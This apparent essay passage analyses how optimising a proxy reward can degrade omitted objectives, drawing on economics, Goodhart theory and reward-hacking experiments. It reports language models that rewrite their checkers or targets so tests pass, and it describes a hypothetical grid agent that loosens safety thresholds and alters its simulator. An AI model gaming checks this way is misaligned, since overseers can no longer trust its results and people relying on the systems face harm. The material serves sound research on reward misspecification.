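f and g are the vectors (f₁, f₂) and (g₁, g₂), with lengths |f| and |g|, and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths only corrects for scale. Baker measures alignment by cos θ, which is 1 when the tasks have the same relative weights in M as in U.

Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, interprets the squared cosine as the share of the best achievable net value that the principal can get by paying for M, if the agent is risk-neutral. When U counts both tasks equally and M counts only the first, the angle between them is 45 degrees, so the share is one half.

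M and U can be highly correlated even when the agent's actions affect them differently. Gibbons gives the example of a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The business cycle moves both, so they may correlate strongly, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, and a manager paid on earnings may neglect the long run. In the extreme case, M depends only on task 1 and U only on task 2. Shared noise could then bring their correlation close to 1, even though paying for M would add nothing to U. Conversely, if the tasks affect M and U identically but M and U have large, independent noise, their correlation is low and the cosine is still 1. The noise matters only if the agent dislikes risk.

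However, the squared cosine ignores how the tasks interact. Budde corrects this by comparing the efforts M produces with the best possible efforts, instead of comparing f with g. The table applies the correction to the earlier cost function, with U = e₁ + e₂ and M = e₁. Each share is a fraction of the possible gain over leaving agents unpaid.

| Cross-partial | Squared cosine | Corrected share | Best rate for e₁ | Change in e₂ per unit of pay |
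|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | +0.67 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| +0.5 (substitutes) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | −0.67 |

Although the reward omits the same task in every row, the principal misses three quarters of the possible gain when the tasks are substitutes and only one quarter when they are complements. The possible gain is three times as large for complements, so the principal loses the same amount of value in both cases.

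Budde's corrected index equals the squared correlation between M and U, without noise, for a single agent whose efforts varied in proportion to exp(−C/T). Baker's approach therefore differs from an ordinary correlation in using the changes in effort that pay would cause, rather than whatever differences already exist. Squaring also removes the sign. If U were e₁ + 3e₂ and the tasks were substitutes, the index would be about 0.04, but the best rate would be −0.5, so the principal would do better to discourage task 1.

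### When the omitted objective can fall without limit

These models describe an agent who stops when the burden of more effort would outweigh the reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) instead models a robot that keeps pushing its reward towards the highest feasible value. The state of the world is a list of attributes, all of which a person values, but the reward that person gives the robot depends on only some of them. Increasing any attribute uses up limited resources, and each attribute has a minimum.

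If the state settles, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a rewarded attribute. This would raise the reward, so the state could not have settled yet.

The main theorem identifies when driving an omitted attribute to its floor is disastrous. It requires that, for every level of true utility u, the set of feasible states at least as good as u is closed and bounded. Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either infeasible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any incomplete reward and any level of true utility, the robot eventually pushes true utility below that level if the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough. The condition is also necessary. If it fails, there is some incomplete reward that the robot can push to the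 limit while true utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

For example, suppose the coding assistant must satisfy exp(M) + exp(V) ≤ 2, and let U = M + V. Since exp(V) is always positive, M must stay below ln 2 (about 0.693), but it can approach that limit as V falls indefinitely.

| M | V | U | V lost per further unit of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.49 | −0.51 | 0.23 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | −1.05 | −0.55 | 4.7 |
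| 0.6 | −1.73 | −1.13 | 10 |
| 0.69 | −5.07 | −4.38 | 317 |

At the start, passing more tests reduces maintainability only a little, and U rises. After M passes zero, U falls, and the last 0.09 increase in M in the table lowers V by 3.3. How far U falls depends on how low V can go. If V cannot go below −1, the assistant stops at M = 0.49 and U returns to its starting value of −0.51. If the floor is −5, U ends at −4.31.

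### A guarantee close to the starting point

The first two rows of the table illustrate a more encouraging theorem from the same paper. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the gain in true utility from a small increase in that attribute, divided by the resources the increase uses. In the example, the sensitivities are exp(−M) for M and exp(−V) for V, which equal 2.72 and 0.61 at the starting point. The assistant therefore raises true utility more by spending resources on passing tests than by spending them on V.

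Under the theorem, raising the reward also raises true utility if the reward includes the attributes with the highest sensitivities at the current state and matches how the person values them, as long as the world stays close enough to that state. The theorem assumes that utility has constant or diminishing returns, that the constraint has constant or increasing costs, and that the robot is efficient, meaning it gives up omitted attributes only as far as it needs to in order to increase rewarded ones.

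The guarantee covers U but not V. According to the proof, an efficient robot never raises an omitted attribute, so V can only stay the same or fall. In the example, V falls from the first step while U improves. The theorem therefore offers no assurance to a designer who cares about maintainability for its own sake, perhaps because a different team has to work with the code.

The guarantee ends where M and V are both zero, because their sensitivities are equal there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose that the person keep updating the reward to contain whichever attributes currently matter most. This gives steady improvement if the robot changes the world slowly compared with the updates. The person has to know which attributes are currently the most sensitive, including those the reward leaves out, but doesn't have to turn every attribute into a reward.

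This result holds only if the robot is efficient. A wasteful robot might destroy a huge amount of V to gain a tiny amount of M, and the person's best response to the worst such robot is to switch it off immediately. Another proposal is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in reward is a gain in true utility. This is the intervention that changes M without changing V, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it would be hard to enforce for a large and unknown set of attributes.

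### How realistic are the conditions?

The theorem about unlimited losses assumes that more of any attribute always leaves less room for the others. This assumption fails when the attributes are complements. Suppose an agent's efforts on two tasks must satisfy ½(e₁² + e₂²) − 0.5e₁e₂ ≤ 6, so that some work on task 2 makes task 1 easier. An agent that neglects task 2 can reach only e₁ = 3.46, while the maximum, e₁ = 4, requires e₂ = 2. An agent rewarded only for e₁ would therefore still choose e₂ = 2. Similarly, if some tidiness helps the coding assistant find bugs, a reward for passing tests would preserve that much tidiness but no more.

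The paper's own example, a system that recommends content, also produces only a limited loss. True utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. In the simulation, true utility first rises, then levels off and falls. The fall is limited because squares are positive on both sides of zero, so making diversity negative would use up resources instead of freeing them. If the reward is the plain sum of its two attributes, the optimum has both at 7.1 and the other two at zero. True utility is then 14.1, compared with a best possible 20.

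Diminishing returns are easier to accept, since few people would give up all maintainability for a few more passed tests. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that their condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity never rises and tends towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that utility and resource use are sums of separate terms for each attribute and resource use never becomes negligible. By contrast, suppose utility and the constraint are both linear, with U = M + γV and k units of V lost per unit of M gained. U then changes by 1 − γk per unit of M, so if γk is below 1, U rises for as long as the robot continues.

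How far an omitted objective can fall depends on the objective. Engineers can rewrite a badly organised program, so the damage is limited to the cost of a rewrite. The loss could be much larger if the omitted objective were the security of a hospital's records. Finally, the theorem describes a fixed reward that the robot pursues to its limit, while developers can stop a training run or change its reward.

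### Nursing homes and factories

Some field studies have found this trade-off and others have not. In the United States, the Nursing Home Quality Initiative required quality scores for nursing homes to be published, but only on selected dimensions. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that scores then improved on the reported dimensions and deteriorated on the unreported ones. Demand became sensitive to the published scores, which gave homes a reason to improve them. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources they devoted to quality, which is consistent with homes moving a given amount of effort towards the reported dimensions.

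*How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, a companion study by Lu, found that nonprofit homes, despite their social mission, responded as strongly as for-profit ones, improving on disclosed dimensions and getting worse on less disclosed ones. If their staff did care more about the hidden dimensions, as Chaigneau's managers do, that was not enough to prevent the decline.

Some of the improvement in scores was real. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health summarises a study of Nursing Home Compare, the federal government's public rating system, which found that many homes trying to raise their scores made real efforts to improve care. This is evidence about e₁, however, and real gains on measured dimensions can occur alongside losses on unmeasured ones.

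Inspections of nursing homes produce a pattern much like the one in the table of paid agents, where pay changed everyone's efforts but not their ranking by ability. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that homes respond strongly to a central inspection on several core dimensions, and that nearly all of these responses disappear as soon as the inspection ends. The ratings are therefore unlikely to reflect a home's usual quality, but they still predict which homes are better than others. This means they can help a family choose among existing homes, even though the inspection itself brings little lasting improvement.

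The factory evidence is more direct, because researchers could observe quality while management saw only quantity. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) studied Chinese factory workers who received a bonus based on the quantity they produced. The researchers hired inspectors to check quality without the workers' knowledge. An earlier version of the paper describes more than 2,200 data points from 126 workers.

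The result depended on how the workers were already paid:

| Base pay | Quantity after the bonus | Quality after the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | Large increase | Sharp decrease |
| Piece rate | Small increase | No clear effect |

Hong and colleagues say that their theoretical model predicts this difference. The quadratic cost function used above does not, because it implies that a bonus of a given size has the same effect whatever the agent already earns. The difference could arise if the cost of extra output climbs more steeply for people who already work fast, since a larger C₁₁ shrinks both responses. In that case, the new bonus would have done little harm to the piece-rate workers' quality. Alternatively, those workers might already have cut quality as far as they could in response to the piece rate. A modest decline among them could also have gone undetected in a sample of this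 size.

Hong and colleagues note that most earlier studies had not found such sharp evidence of workers trading quality for quantity. Gibbons cites research by the economist Edward Lazear on a firm that installs car windscreens. Output increased when the firm replaced salaries with piece rates, partly because the new pay encouraged harder work (intervention) and partly because it attracted and kept workers who benefited from it (selection). Gibbons treats this as an exception, because few jobs are as narrowly defined and as easy to monitor as fitting a windscreen.

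## When does strong optimisation reverse the direction?

An omitted objective can rise and then fall even if training only selects among existing behaviours. Suppose the coding assistant responds to a request with one of three kinds of patch. About half of its patches fail the tests, and about half are sound. One in a hundred consists of special cases, one for each test, and gets the highest score but is almost impossible to maintain.

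| Behaviour | Base probability | M | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing patch | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Sound patch | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| Special cases | 0.01 | 2 | −5 |

Under the base policy, M and V have a correlation of 0.43, and δ is 0.62. A designer would therefore expect optimisation to improve maintainability. The next table gives the effect of reweighting by exp(tM), with γ = 1 for the true objective U.

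| t | KL (nats) | Share of special cases | Average M | Average V | Average U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1% | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 0.07 | 3% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| 1.4 | 0.24 | 6% | 0.88 | 0.45 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 12% | 1.01 | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 28% | 1.24 | −0.70 | 0.55 |

At first, V rises because sound patches replace failing ones. But reweighting multiplies the weight of sound patches by exp(t) and the weight of special cases by exp(2t), so the ratio of special cases to sound patches keeps growing. The covariance falls to zero at about t = 0.77 and is negative after that. By t = 1.4, V has lost its whole gain, although the KL is only about a third of the KL from discarding half of the patches. At t = 3, V is −0.70, whereas extrapolating from the starting slope would give 0.90. As t grows further, V approaches −5.

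The designer could in principle predict this reversal. The third-order average, which gives the covariance's rate of change, is −0.12 at the start, so the covariance is already falling. But that negative value depends on the special cases, and a sample of 50 patches has a 61 per cent chance of containing no special cases. M and V would then be perfectly correlated in the sample.

Overall quality, U, keeps improving until about t = 1.36, by which time V has lost nearly all of its gain. Most of the experiments below track U and not V. If M rises and U falls, V must have fallen, as long as γ is positive, but V may have moved either way if U rises.

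### Errors with heavy tails

A gain in V can also disappear without any behaviour as bad as the special cases. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat a proxy reward as the sum of true utility and an error. Their mathematics works equally well for an omitted objective that contributes to the measured reward, so let

M = V + X,

where X is everything else that affects the score, such as flaws in the tests. If X is independent of V, the covariance of M and V is the variance of V, which is positive. The covariance rule therefore predicts that V will rise.

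Whether V keeps rising depends on the tail of the error, X. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose V is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the designer keeps only the patches with the highest M. The table compares a bell-curve error with standard deviation 1 and a heavy-tailed error that exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1.

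| Share of patches kept | Average V, bell-curve error | Average V, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| 1% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.02 |

To reach a threshold of 100, a patch with V = +1 needs an error of at least 99, and a patch with V = −1 needs one of at least 101. If errors follow a bell curve, the larger error is vastly less likely than the smaller one. With the heavy-tailed error, the probabilities are 1 in 9,801 for the smaller error and 1 in 10,201 for the larger, so being easy to maintain hardly helps a patch reach the threshold. The patches at the very top are there because of their errors, and their average V is close to the average for all patches before selection.

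But average V never falls below its starting level. A patch with V = +1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than a patch with V = −1, so it is always at least as likely to pass. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a 2023 post by Thomas and Kwa, states more generally that if the error is independent of V, selecting on the proxy does no worse on average than choosing at random. Thomas and Kwa also point out that this guarantee disappears without independence. In the three-behaviour example, the error, M − V, is 0 for failing and sound patches and 7 for special cases, so it is largest where V is lowest.

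Kwa and colleagues prove that the gain in average V vanishes in the limit if X meets a technical condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed and the tail of V is lighter than that of X by more than a linear factor. If the tail of X is lighter than any exponential and V has no upper limit, average V instead grows without bound.

They also show that a KL penalty doesn't solve the problem. In the heavy-tailed example, X exceeds 1,000 in one patch in a million. Raising this to one in a hundred adds about 20 to average M, at a KL of 0.08 nats. If the policy instead makes X exceed a million in one patch in 100,000, average M again rises by about 20, but the KL is only 0.00015 nats. A policy can therefore earn an enormous reward while almost all its patches, and so its average V, stay the same. This holds even if X and V are not independent.

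Exponential reweighting, by contrast, raises the average of V when the error X is independent of V and light-tailed. Since exp(tM) = exp(tV) exp(tX), the error's factor cancels out of the average of V, which rises with t at the rate Var_t(V) however noisy the score is. With a heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(tX) is infinite for every positive t, so the reweighted policy does not exist.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, which are neural networks trained to predict human ratings, and found scores consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that one of the models would give an extreme score. The best text they found was so improbable that a language model producing it 1 per cent of the time would use about 13 nats to raise its average reward by about 0.02. A designer can rule out heavy tails by giving the reward an upper limit, which some rewards, such as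 the share of tests passed, already have. An upper limit protects V only from the effect of heavy tails. The scores in the three-behaviour example have an upper limit of 2, and V still falls.

### Regressional and extremal effects

Manheim and Garrabrant would place these mechanisms in different categories. Their regressional category covers cases where selecting on a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. This happens with every imperfect proxy and is usually mild. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, show that if V and X are independent bell curves, average V rises by

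Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

for each unit of M. This fraction is simply δ for M = V + X. More noise makes it smaller but can't make it negative. A heavy-tailed error is also regressional, but so severe that it eventually cancels the whole gain.

The three-behaviour example shows an extremal effect, in which selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant divide these effects into two types. In a change in regime, the relationship differs beyond some point, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument can measure accurately. In model insufficiency, the designer's model is too simple or rests on too few observations, and its inaccuracy matters only at more extreme values. The example involves a change in regime, because V rises by 1 over the first unit of M and falls by 6 over the second. If the designer fits a straight line to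 50 patches, it also involves model insufficiency.

Selection alone can produce the failures in both categories, but not those in the causal category, which covers the interventions on grades and shared causes described earlier. In the adversarial category, the failure results from another agent's goals. The multitask model's paid agents belong there because they change what they do in response to an incentive.

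Comparing V's final level with its starting level helps to tell these cases apart. An independent heavy-tailed error could explain why V rises and then returns towards its starting level, but under pure selection an independent error can't explain why V ends below that level.

### When optimisation reaches a limit

A reversal can occur even if M and V are both simple sums with no unusual behaviour at high scores. Suppose the assistant spends a share x of its time fixing test failures, a share y tidying code, and the rest idle. Tidying exposes some bugs, so M = x + 0.5y, while V = y. At the start, x and y are both 0.2.

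The quickest way to raise M is to increase both shares, with y growing half as fast as x. This works until no idle time is left. From then on, the assistant can raise M only by replacing tidying with fixing.

| Stage | x | y | M | V | U with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| No idle time left | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Maximum M | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |

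V doubles and then falls to zero, and data from the first stage would contain no sign of the coming trade-off.

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains reversals with the same geometry in many more dimensions. It describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Every reward function is a weighted sum of these frequencies. The achievable sets of frequencies form a solid with flat faces, and an optimiser moves through it in the direction that raises the proxy reward M fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, the true reward rises as long as the path stays inside the solid. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, which may lower the true reward. Each further face is another chance for a reversal, and a smaller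 angle makes reversals less likely.

To see how common reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues built small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated true and proxy rewards. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose and later fell as optimisation became stronger. This figure includes falls of any size from the peak, so the true reward may still have ended above its starting level in some of these experiments. The figure is also a poor guide to practice, because designers choose their proxies rather than generating them at random.

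Karwowski and colleagues also devised a rule for stopping early that assumes the designer can bound the angle between the two rewards. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any true reward within that angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. It prevented every fall in their experiments, but lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

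### Reversals despite a positive correlation

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments. They varied the strength of optimisation by training neural networks of different sizes. The table shows how the true reward changed with network size.

| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
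| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed monitored only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Pandemic | Weight on public health too small | No |
| Pandemic | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | Weight on smooth movement too small | No |
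| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting added | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk in place of financial cost | Yes, without a sudden change |

The pandemic proxy that omits political cost is the clearest case of an unmeasured objective. The larger network tightened restrictions earlier, which kept both average infections and average restrictions low. It did well on everything the proxy measured, but it imposed strict rules while the public could see few signs of illness, which is politically costly.

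In the traffic simulation, the change was sudden because the larger networks adopted a different strategy, so extrapolating the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted it. Smaller networks let the car they controlled merge onto the highway, which slightly slowed the traffic behind it. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Average speed rose because the many cars already on the highway went faster, but the passengers in the stopped car made no progress.

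Pan and colleagues then checked whether these proxies had been bad from the start. They ran each policy 30 times and correlated its proxy reward with its true reward, once near the start of training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. The true reward fell even in cases where both correlations were clearly positive. Only one of the environments they tested, traffic with speed in place of commute time, had a negative correlation. Still, pairs of proxy and true rewards with very high correlations showed no reward hacking, and pairs with negative correlations showed the most.

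The correlation can stay positive because it compares runs of the same policy. A trained policy's runs may tend to do well or badly on both measures together, even when its average true reward is far below that of an earlier policy. Similarly, the paid agents in the multitask model kept a perfect correlation after all of them had cut their effort on the second task. Thirty runs are also so few that, about three times out of four, they would miss a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of runs.

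Laidlaw and colleagues compared the optimised policy with the base policy, which is the comparison that matters most for the direction of change. In all five of their environments, the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated under the base policy. One environment uses a large reward model as the true reward for a chatbot and a smaller one as the proxy. Another is a grid in which a robot waters tomatoes but earns extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives true rewards, which are comparable only within a row.

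| Environment | Base policy | Proxy optimised without a penalty | Proxy with the best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomato grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

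Without a penalty, the true reward fell below its starting level every time, which an independent heavy-tailed error does not explain well. Laidlaw and colleagues instead point to behaviour that was very rare under the base policy, which makes these reversals extremal. One example is waiting indefinitely on a ramp, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Training on the same proxies improved on the base policy in all five environments when it also penalised distance from that policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a guarantee for this approach. However, the penalised column shows the best result from several kinds and strengths of penalty, chosen using the true reward, which a designer usually can't measure. Training without a penalty failed in all five environments, but this doesn't show how often such training fails in general, because Laidlaw and colleagues took three of the environments from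 earlier work as known examples of reward hacking.

### Learned reward models

The best-known measurements of a reversal in language models come from Gao and colleagues, who worked with GPT-3 models in 2022. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they replaced human judgement with the score of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold reward. They then trained smaller reward models on the larger model's preferences and optimised language models against these proxies.

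The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted its change:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which means four times the KL. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL. The best-of-n formula passed a real test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted results at 10.

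Under the Gaussian model, the gold reward would keep rising in proportion to d, so β would be zero. Gao and colleagues concluded that the noise must have a different distribution or that another kind of Goodhart effect was present. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at any given KL divergence, so it acted only as early stopping.

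Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated this kind of experiment with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold reward, and the proxies were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and looked for the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached with each proxy, for n up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Exponential reweighting gave the same pattern.

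Their theory explains why data limits useful optimisation. If gold rewards are independent bell curves with standard deviation σ, and N is the number of comparisons, the gain in gold reward is at most

σ √(2 min{KL, log(1 + 2pN)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once the KL exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this ceiling. Data raises it very slowly. Doubling the ceiling takes roughly the fourth power of the number of relevant comparisons, so a thousand would have to become about a trillion.

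The ceiling implies that gold reward levels off rather than falls. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' construction gives each answer its expected gold reward given the data. Such a proxy is right on average about whatever answer the policy selects, so stronger selection on it can't lower the expected gold reward. A fall therefore requires a proxy that systematically overestimates the gold reward of some of the answers it ranks highest. The exact shape of the curve is less certain than the existence of diminishing returns. For the smallest proxies, a logarithm fitted almost as well as the square root of a logarithm, with an R² of 0.990 against 0.992.

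*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a more pessimistic result about a different quantity, the gap in true reward between a model trained on the true reward and one trained on the proxy. The effect of using the proxy grows exponentially as the KL penalty weakens. But the gap can widen while the proxy-trained model still improves, so a large gap does not by itself imply a reversal.

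Reversals can also happen quickly. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), ordinary reinforcement learning raised the proxy reward to about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward improved early and then collapsed. The researchers also restricted the updates to a few directions they trusted. With five such directions, the true reward was still 0.529 after two passes through the data, close to the highest peak of any method, 0.541.

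### A rare hack that took over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which the true reward can be measured exactly. A language model must combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It writes its answer in one file, and a second file checks it. The model earns the proxy reward if the check passes, so it can earn that reward by solving the problem, but also by changing the target or making the checker accept anything. The true reward, which training never used, is whether the expression solves the original problem.

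Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight ordinary models by reinforcement learning. Two learned to exploit a loophole, while the other six got better at the real task even though the loophole was open throughout.

The researchers then took the models that had not cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions by a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed the check, and about 1.2 per cent of these were hacks. The models still almost never cheated after this stage, but cheating spread rapidly in some of them during reinforcement learning. In the final evaluation, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated more than 96 per cent of the time, and their true reward collapsed. When the researchers removed the hacks from the imitation data for one of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero and the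 share of problems it really solved rose to about 78 per cent.

A rare behaviour took over here, as in the three-behaviour example, but the mechanism must be different. In that example, special cases scored higher than sound patches, whereas here a hack and a genuine solution earn the same reward for passing. If each prompt had its own set of probabilities, reweighting would multiply both probabilities by the same factor, so genuine solutions could not become rarer. Replacing the checker probably took over because it benefits from practice on every problem, like reward-seeking in *Physics of RL*, while each genuine solution needs its own arithmetic. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* also found changes that the covariance between reward and visible behaviour could not predict.

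The cheating carried over to other programming tasks. On HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's passing answers that a monitoring model classified as hacks rose from 4 to 41 per cent. The models copied expected results into their code, which was a different hack from the one they had used in training.

### Where strong optimisation did no harm

Six of eight models improved on Countdown-Code with the loophole open, and four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as networks grew. One of these harmless proxies rewarded the Riverraid player for surviving while shooting as little as possible, even though players normally raise the game's score, the true reward, by shooting enemies. Larger networks did shoot less, but they also flew better and survived much longer. Their scores rose because the points they collected for passing checkpoints outweighed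 those they lost by shooting less.

A proxy that is harmless in one test can do harm in another. The Riverraid proxy with too little weight on smooth movement did not lower the true reward as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent on it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then declined. Some agents trained on the shooting proxy also found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it was safe and scored well on the proxy.

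Some of the other successes can be explained by limited optimisation. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) compares a standard KL penalty with a method that only encourages varied answers. On models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, training with a well-tuned KL penalty stayed stable at a learning rate where the other method overoptimised. But the larger model's KL divergence stayed small, so its success is evidence only that limited optimisation is safe.

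The training algorithm can also delay a reversal. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient methods, the family that includes GRPO. In the simplest version of its model, each answer has an adjustable score that grows at a rate equal to the answer's probability times its advantage. In the three-behaviour example, the starting rates are 0.50 × 0.48 = 0.24 for sound patches and 0.01 × 1.48 = 0.015 for special cases. Sound patches therefore gain 16 times as fast, even though special cases have the higher reward. Under exponential reweighting, special cases gain twice as fast as sound patches. If we follow the policy gradient equation forward, average V climbs above 0.9 before the special cases begin to take over, compared with a peak of 0.52 under reweighting.

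Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the proxy and the true reward differ only on answers that are very unlikely at the start of training, training on either gives almost the same policy for a limited time. The maximum starting probability their bound allows shrinks exponentially with training time, so the guarantee is much weaker for long runs than for short ones.

They also show that some errors in a reward help. Policy gradient methods can get stuck for a very long time on an answer that is mediocre but common. A proxy that wrongly gives this answer a low reward steers the model away from it, and the true reward can then rise faster than if the model had trained on the true reward. In the three-behaviour example, getting stuck would be good for V, because the answer with the middling M has the highest V.

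### Do more capable optimisers reverse sooner?

Pan and colleagues found that larger networks were more likely to exploit a flawed proxy. Gao and colleagues found no such effect between language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same. Khalifa and colleagues found mixed results. After the contaminated training, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters cheated the most, but Llama 3.1, also with 8 billion, hardly cheated.

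The results may differ partly because of what larger size allowed the models to do. In the traffic simulation, larger networks found a strategy that smaller ones did not use. Gao and colleagues' two language models both started with a wide range of possible answers, and the proxy made the same errors on those answers for both models.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers the extreme case of an agent that knows its environment and finds the best policy for a fixed reward based on outcomes. The paper assumes that acting at random is harmless, because an agent needs skill to change the world much, and that pursuing an arbitrary goal with great skill is usually disastrous. Under these conditions, a proxy is safe to maximise only if it contains an impractically large amount of information about what the designer wants.

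Their example is a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. An incompetent agent would struggle to get any change accepted, but a highly competent one could loosen the thresholds to reduce outages and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass. Each shutdown prevented this way weakens protection from a large blackout, which is the omitted objective.

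The argument depends on its assumptions about the environment, which Marklund and colleagues illustrate with examples but do not measure. Like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, it also assumes that nobody stops the agent or revises its reward. In the same model, limiting the agent's capability to the right degree avoids catastrophe and produces valuable outcomes, even though the agent still pursues the flawed reward.

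## How strongly can a proxy be optimised before the direction is no longer guaranteed?

A designer who plans to stop training early needs to know how early. The covariance rule gives the direction of the first small step, but in the three-behaviour example maintainability reversed direction soon afterwards. Econometrics has a general formula for the error that an omitted variable causes, and with small changes the same algebra gives a range for the change in V after any amount of training.

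### Two errors and their covariance

A regression slope is a weighted average of outcomes. In the eight-patch example, the short slope of 1.5 is the average of U after multiplying it by +1 for patches with M = +1 and by −1 for the rest. The long regression, which also includes V, uses the weights (M − 0.5V)/0.75, which give more influence to patches whose M is unusual given their V. The two regressions differ both in the U they predict for each patch and in the weight they give it. The table shows each difference as long minus short.

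| M, V | Patches | Difference in predicted U | Difference in weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.33 | −0.17 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | −1.5 |
| −1, −1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.33 | −0.17 |

Over the eight patches, the product averages −0.5, which equals the long slope of 1 minus the short slope of 1.5, or −γδ. Chernozhukov and colleagues prove that the long answer minus the short one always equals the covariance of the two errors.

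A covariance can't be larger than the product of the two standard deviations, here 0.87 and 0.58, which multiply to 0.5. The bias reaches that limit in this example because the errors are perfectly correlated. In general, an economist can work out the largest possible bias without observing the omitted variable if they can say how much it could add to the prediction of the outcome and how much it could change the weights.

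The formula applies to slopes and also, for example, to the effect of a policy that changes how common different kinds of case are. The weight on each case is then its new probability divided by its old one, which is the w of the Price equation.

### The same algebra for drift

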